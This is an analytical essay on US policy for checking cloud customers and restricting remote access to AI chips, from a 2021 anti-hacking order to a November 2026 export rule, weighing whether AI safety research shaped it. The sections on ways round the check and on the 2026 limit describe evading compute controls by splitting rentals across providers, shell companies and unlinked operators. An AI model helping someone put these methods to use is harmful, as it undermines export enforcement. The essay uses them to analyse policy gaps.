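On 19 January 2021, his last full day in office, Donald Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies identify their foreign customers, in order to stop hackers. In 2023 AI researchers took up the idea as a way to see who was training powerful models and to stop Chinese companies from renting chips they could not buy. Biden's AI order that October combined the concerns about hacking and AI. But the rule that finally restricted renting, issued in November 2026, was based on export law instead. It came from an administration whose advisers attacked AI safety groups.

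### An order against hackers

Trump's Executive Order 13984 was meant to make it harder for foreign hackers to rent American servers under false names, attack American companies from them, and abandon them before investigators arrive with a court order. Cloud providers would have to record each foreign customer's name, address, payment details and internet addresses. The Commerce Department could also bar providers from serving particular foreign customers, or customers in countries that hackers used heavily.

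The order came a few weeks after investigators discovered that hackers had entered federal agencies through an update to SolarWinds software. Trump based it on a national emergency Obama had declared over hacking in 2015. The order did not concern AI.

Biden kept the order. Commerce asked for public comments in September 2021 but still had not proposed a rule two years later. AI risk researchers cannot have started the policy of identifying cloud customers, because it was already official, though unfinished, the day before Matheny's future colleagues began arriving at the White House.

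### Renting what China could not buy

The October 2022 controls stopped Nvidia from selling A100s to China, but Chinese companies could still rent them abroad. This was possible because, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that supplying computing power over a network was not subject to export rules. With a rental, the chip stayed where it was and the customer received only the results of its calculations.

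The gap became public in March 2023, when the Financial Times reported that iFlytek, a Chinese voice-recognition company on the Entity List, was renting A100s. That spring, CSET's *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud* (Dohmen, Feldgoise and colleagues, 2023) examined the government's legal options. In June, *Chinese Firms Are Evading Chip Controls* (Fist, Heim and Schneider, 2023) described the problem for a wider audience in Foreign Policy. Both pieces were about making export controls work. Any official who read the newspapers could have identified the same problem, though not in the same legal detail.

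Janet Egan and Lennart Heim added the safety argument on 20 October 2023, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They modelled their scheme on the rules that require banks to know who their customers are so that they can detect money laundering. They thought a similar duty on cloud companies would close the export gap and give the government warning of sudden advances in AI. Microsoft had already proposed customer checks for powerful AI in May 2023.

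Egan and Heim also argued that renting out chips gives a government finer control than selling them. Once Nvidia has shipped a chip, nobody can easily take it back. A cloud company can let a customer use a hundred chips but not ten thousand, and can cut the customer off at any time.

### How a customer check works

The provider first identifies the customer. For a company, this means checking its registration, its address and who owns or controls it, because the account may be in a subsidiary's name.

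The provider then measures how much computing the customer uses. It does not need to look at the customer's data or code, since its own billing records show how many chips the customer rented, of what type, and for how long. Suppose a customer rents 20,000 H100s for 60 days. At full speed they could perform

20,000 × (9.89 × 10^14 operations a second) × (5.18 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 1.03 × 10^26 operations.

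A scheme also needs a trigger, an amount of use above which the provider must act. If the trigger is 10^26 operations, this customer's chips could perform just over that amount if fully used. But chips in a large training run do useful work only about 40 percent of the time, so the customer will probably perform about 4 × 10^25 operations. The provider would therefore have to act if the rule counts what the chips could do, but not if it counts what they probably did.

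When a customer goes above the trigger, the provider reports them to the government, which can ask what the model is for. As a last step, the provider closes the account if the customer is on a banned list or will not answer.

Heim, Fist and colleagues worked out these duties in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). They wanted providers to protect models from theft, keep records, verify what customers were doing and help enforce the rules. For example, a provider might tell a training run from ordinary use by the pattern of traffic between its chips. The paper came out in March 2024, after both Biden's order and the Commerce proposal of January 2024, so it could not have influenced either.

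### Ways round the check

The customer in the example could rent 5,000 H100s from each of four providers. Each provider would count about 2.6 × 10^25 operations and report nothing. Only someone who saw all four sets of records could calculate the total. Splitting one training run between distant sites slows it down because the chips have to exchange results over longer and slower connections, but engineers have been finding ways to reduce how much the chips exchange.

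Shell companies are harder to detect. A Chinese developer can set up a company in Singapore with a local director, a bank account and an office. Its papers will be genuine, so a provider that checks only the papers will approve it. Asking who really owns the company helps only if the answer is true. Otherwise the provider has to investigate, which is slow and expensive, and it loses a large customer if it finds a Chinese owner.

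Customer checks also don't cover developers that own their chips. If only American providers have to run the checks, a Malaysian company can buy Nvidia's chips and rent them out without checking its customers. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, later built its business on renting out Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

### Two ideas in one order

Biden combined the hacking measure with the AI measure in section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110. He told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer that used their computers to train a large AI model "with potential capabilities that could be used in ...". Foreign companies that resold American cloud services would have to make the same reports and identify their own customers.

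Biden's order referred to cyber activity because it used the emergency powers behind Trump's 2021 order, which covered hacking. The models therefore had to be ones that could help hackers. To identify them, Biden's order set the same interim thresholds for training compute and cluster size that it used for American developers' reports.

Trump had sought the names of cloud customers. Biden also sought the size of the models they were training, which is the best evidence that research on AI compute influenced cloud policy. Model size is of little use in investigating ordinary hacking, but it was exactly the information AI governance researchers wanted. The compute threshold links the cloud section to the small network that had promoted such thresholds in 2023.

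It is much weaker evidence for Egan and Heim's paper in particular. They published it ten days before Biden signed the order, and lawyers had presumably written most of the text by then. Officials could have seen a draft or talked to Heim, who was well known in the field. But Microsoft's proposal was five months old and Trump's order was already in place. An official who knew both could have added a requirement to report training runs without reading any research on cloud checks.

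Commerce published its proposed rule in January 2024, three years after Trump's order. It would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to run a customer identification programme, find out who really owned each foreign customer, and report training runs for large models. The department left the technical definition of those models for later. Raimondo, the official in charge of the rule, told Reuters that month that the government did not want China or other unwelcome users training models on American cloud services, and that chips in American data centres were another route around the export controls. She thus explained the rule partly as a China measure, although its legal basis concerned hacking and its reporting requirement came from the AI order.

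Commerce had not finished the rule when Trump returned to office and revoked Biden's order. The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports on training runs, but Trump's own 2021 order on identity checks stayed in force.

### Bringing the cloud under export law

Meanwhile, members of Congress were trying to change the export law itself. In 2024 the Republican Mike Lawler introduced the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control access to restricted items over a network as it controls shipments of them. The House passed the bill that September, but the Senate did not act. Lawler reintroduced it in 2025, arguing that China could "access our tech through the cloud", and the House has passed that version too, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

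Lawler's bill gives BIS the power to refuse remote access, which is mainly what somebody worried about China needs. Unlike a customer identification scheme, it creates no reports or record of who is training what. Somebody worried about accidents would want the reports, since an American developer can cause an accident as easily as a Chinese one.

BIS was already using its rules for chip sales to set conditions on renting computing power. Hogan Lovells noted that the certificate allied buyers had to sign under the Diffusion Rule ruled out transfers beyond the allied countries, even through cloud access. When Trump's officials dropped that rule in May 2025, they warned cloud companies that training AI models for Chinese customers could require a licence if the companies knew the work would support weapons or military intelligence.

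The January 2026 rule that opened the way to H200 sales, as published in the Federal Register, requires the buyer to use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to keep banned parties from using the chips remotely. A Chinese company that bought H200s would therefore have to check its own cloud customers on behalf of the US government. Although the rule's main purpose was to allow more chip sales, KYC, a term from banking, had by then become an ordinary part of export licensing.

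Congress also considered a gentler bill, the Cloud Security Act, which the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, introduced in June 2026. It would allow cloud companies to report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department but not require them to, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Gottheimer said companies needed "legal clarity" to report customers they suspected.

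### The November 2026 rule

BIS released its rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, without waiting for Lawler's bill, and the rule took effect three days later. It left the sale of computing time outside export law and instead regulated the chips according to what their owner does with them.

A company now needs a licence to ship advanced AI chips to an overseas data centre if it knows the centre will supply a "significant" volume of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or the other countries under a US arms embargo. A company based elsewhere counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is in China. BIS will judge applications case by case, unlike under the 2022 ban.

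The duty continues after delivery. If a data centre in Malaysia buys chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company, the change of use requires a licence. Data centres that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days to keep serving them, or "face future export restrictions".

"Significant" means that the chips serving these customers have a combined total processing performance (the score BIS uses for chips) of more than 12 million. An H100 scores 15,824, so the limit is about 758 H100s. At realistic speeds, that many could repeat the training of GPT-3, a model from 2020, in about 12 days, but would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations.

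Parts of the rule address familiar ways of evading customer checks. Operators must look for indirect ownership and add up computing power across "linked" data centres, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as sites that share resources and balance work between them as one system. An operator therefore cannot avoid the limit by dividing a Chinese customer's chips between two linked data centres.

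A customer might still get around the limit by renting from unrelated operators. Suppose ten operators, none with any other Chinese customers, each rent it 700 H100s. Each operator is below the limit, but the customer has 7,000 chips. If the customer combined them for one training run, BIS might well consider the sites linked, but no single operator would know about the link, and the licence requirement depends on what the operator knows.

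The second part of the rule requires a licence for any shipment of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS thinks chips sent there are more likely than usual to end up elsewhere. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) criticised BIS for not giving its evidence for each country. BIS can add more countries, and it threatened penalties, including import restrictions, against countries that tolerate evasion.

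There are two large exemptions:

- Chinese companies can go on renting chips for the systems that recommend products in online shops or posts on social media. BIS sees less danger in these.
- Nobody needs a licence to send chips to the five countries if the company receiving them has its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's, in the United States. The supplier must file reports, which are monthly according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

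The second exemption covers only the country rule, so an American company's data centre in Malaysia is still subject to the limit on serving Chinese customers.

The rule's legal basis also makes one gap hard to avoid. The rule controls exports to overseas data centres, so it does not cover a Chinese company that rents American chips inside the United States, because those chips have not been exported. Trump's 2021 order and the 2024 proposal were meant to identify such customers, and Lawler's bill would let BIS refuse them.

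### Megaspeed and the fight over the rule

Megaspeed had used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across Southeast Asia and then sold computing power to large Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. Such renting was generally legal before the November rule, but American officials also suspected Megaspeed of passing on the chips themselves to China, which was illegal. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in the week before the rule came out, after scrutiny of his ties to Alice Huang, a former head of Megaspeed.

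The scandal divided the Treasury and Commerce departments. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said that Treasury and other agencies had pressed Commerce for months to act on Megaspeed. Rhodium Group cites reports that Commerce paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and that it delayed an Entity List decision. Commerce and the Justice Department replied in a joint statement that Commerce had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, had asked Nvidia for its records in May 2025, and had visited Megaspeed's sites with the Singapore police. Trump suggested that Howard Lutnick, the Commerce secretary, might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China. Commerce added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian organisations to the Entity List on 23 November.

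The quarrel shows in the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), in which the bureau said that Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to act. (Trump had ordered officials to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".) Normally BIS drafts a chip rule and the other departments comment on it. McGuire, who had worked on the 2022 controls, told The Wall Street Journal that the new arrangement was unprecedented. He took it as proof that Commerce had resisted "to the bitter end".

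Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the scandal. It was the first to follow the scandal, but it probably didn't originate there. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* reported that officials were preparing a rule they might show to companies as early as September. Shortly before the release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* said that Commerce was finishing one, which could help it answer its critics. These reports also suggest that McGuire's account is a little too simple. Commerce may have been working on its own rule and lost control of it, or may have wanted a weaker one.

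The scandal probably brought the rule forward and may have made it stricter. The administration needed to be seen to act, because Commerce had already lost the argument in public and the Democrats, who were likely to investigate, had just won control of Congress.

### Looking for a debt to the research

Any influence the researchers had on the 2026 rule could show in its text, its design, or what the people who wrote it have said about it.

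*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), offers very little evidence that AI safety research influenced the new control. It lists the dangers as better weapons, cyber-espionage and sabotage, "algorithmic theft, and weaponized disinformation". The list does not include AI that escapes human control or the 2024 memory rule's warning about weapons made by non-experts. The text also has no phrase like the one about "deception or obfuscation" that tied the 2023 order to a particular research paper. BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls".

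In the same document, BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule, which removed the control on the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That control was the part of export law closest to the researchers' way of thinking, so officials who had adopted that thinking would have had some reason to keep it.

The design looks more familiar, with its ownership checks, measure of usage and quantitative trigger.

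| Measure | Who has the duty | Trigger | What happens | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13984 (January 2021) | American cloud companies | any foreign account | identity check | hacking |
| Egan and Heim's scheme (October 2023) | cloud companies | enough computing to train a frontier model | identity check, records, reports to government | dangerous AI; gaps in export controls |
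| Biden's order and the proposed rule (2023–2024) | American cloud companies and foreign resellers | any foreign account; a large training run | identity check; report to government | hacking helped by AI |
| BIS rule (November 2026) | chip exporters and overseas data centres | more than 12 million TPP for companies from China and other embargoed countries | licence | Chinese military and intelligence use |

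But each of these features has a more direct source. BIS had been measuring chips by processing performance since 2022 and considering where a company is headquartered since 2023. The Diffusion Rule had already capped the total performance that a foreign buyer could import. Treasury enforces customer checks on American banks, so its officials are unlikely to have needed a paper on AI to learn about them.

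The limit also suits a different purpose from Egan and Heim's. They wanted a trigger high enough to single out the few customers who might be building dangerous models, and they wanted officials to adjust it as AI changed. Biden's order had a similar aim and set its cluster threshold at about 100,000 H100s, some 130 times the 2026 rule's limit of 758 chips. The lower limit catches many customers who could not come close to training a leading model. That makes sense if the aim is to leave Chinese companies with less computing power for any serious purpose, including running existing models.

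The accounts by the people involved support the same conclusion. The press release is about companies getting round controls on physical shipments. Moolenaar's statement, in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), is about keeping chips from "our foremost enemy" and protecting the American lead. Bessent complained about Megaspeed and Commerce's slowness. The press release names departments but not individual drafters, so a link to AI safety research through somebody's earlier career remains possible, but nobody has described one.

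David Sacks did connect the scandal with AI safety. According to Rhodium, he questioned suspicions that Alice Huang was working for Chinese intelligence, and presented Jensen Huang's fall as a win for Anthropic's "safetyist" allies. This is a claim about who benefited. Anthropic had campaigned for tighter controls and got some, but so did Moolenaar, Lawler and Bessent. Sacks had been attacking safety groups for months and had reason to think they were involved in an ally's downfall.

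It is also hard to see how those groups could have written the rule. The lack of credit to them is only weak evidence that they didn't help, because an official who wanted Trump's approval would have gained nothing by citing them and would have kept quiet about any help. The other explanations for the rule are stronger evidence. Chinese companies had been openly renting restricted chips for more than three years, the House had twice voted to stop them, and a scandal had made the practice front-page news. Under that much pressure, an administration that had never heard of Egan or Heim would probably have produced something similar.

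The researchers may have influenced policy at an earlier stage. CSET and CNAS staff published on cloud access a few months before BIS asked the public, in October 2023, how it should deal with it. Their work gave Congress and BIS a clear account of the legal gap while it was still a specialist concern, which could have helped Lawler's bill advance. But BIS took another three years to write a rule.

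An indirect link is more convincing. The 2026 rule stops Chinese companies from renting chips because the 2022 rule stopped them from buying the same chips. Without the 2022 ban, they would have had no restriction to avoid by renting, and Megaspeed would have had far fewer Chinese customers. The small White House team that produced the ban is therefore also partly responsible for the remote access rule, although its members had left government nearly two years before Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it.
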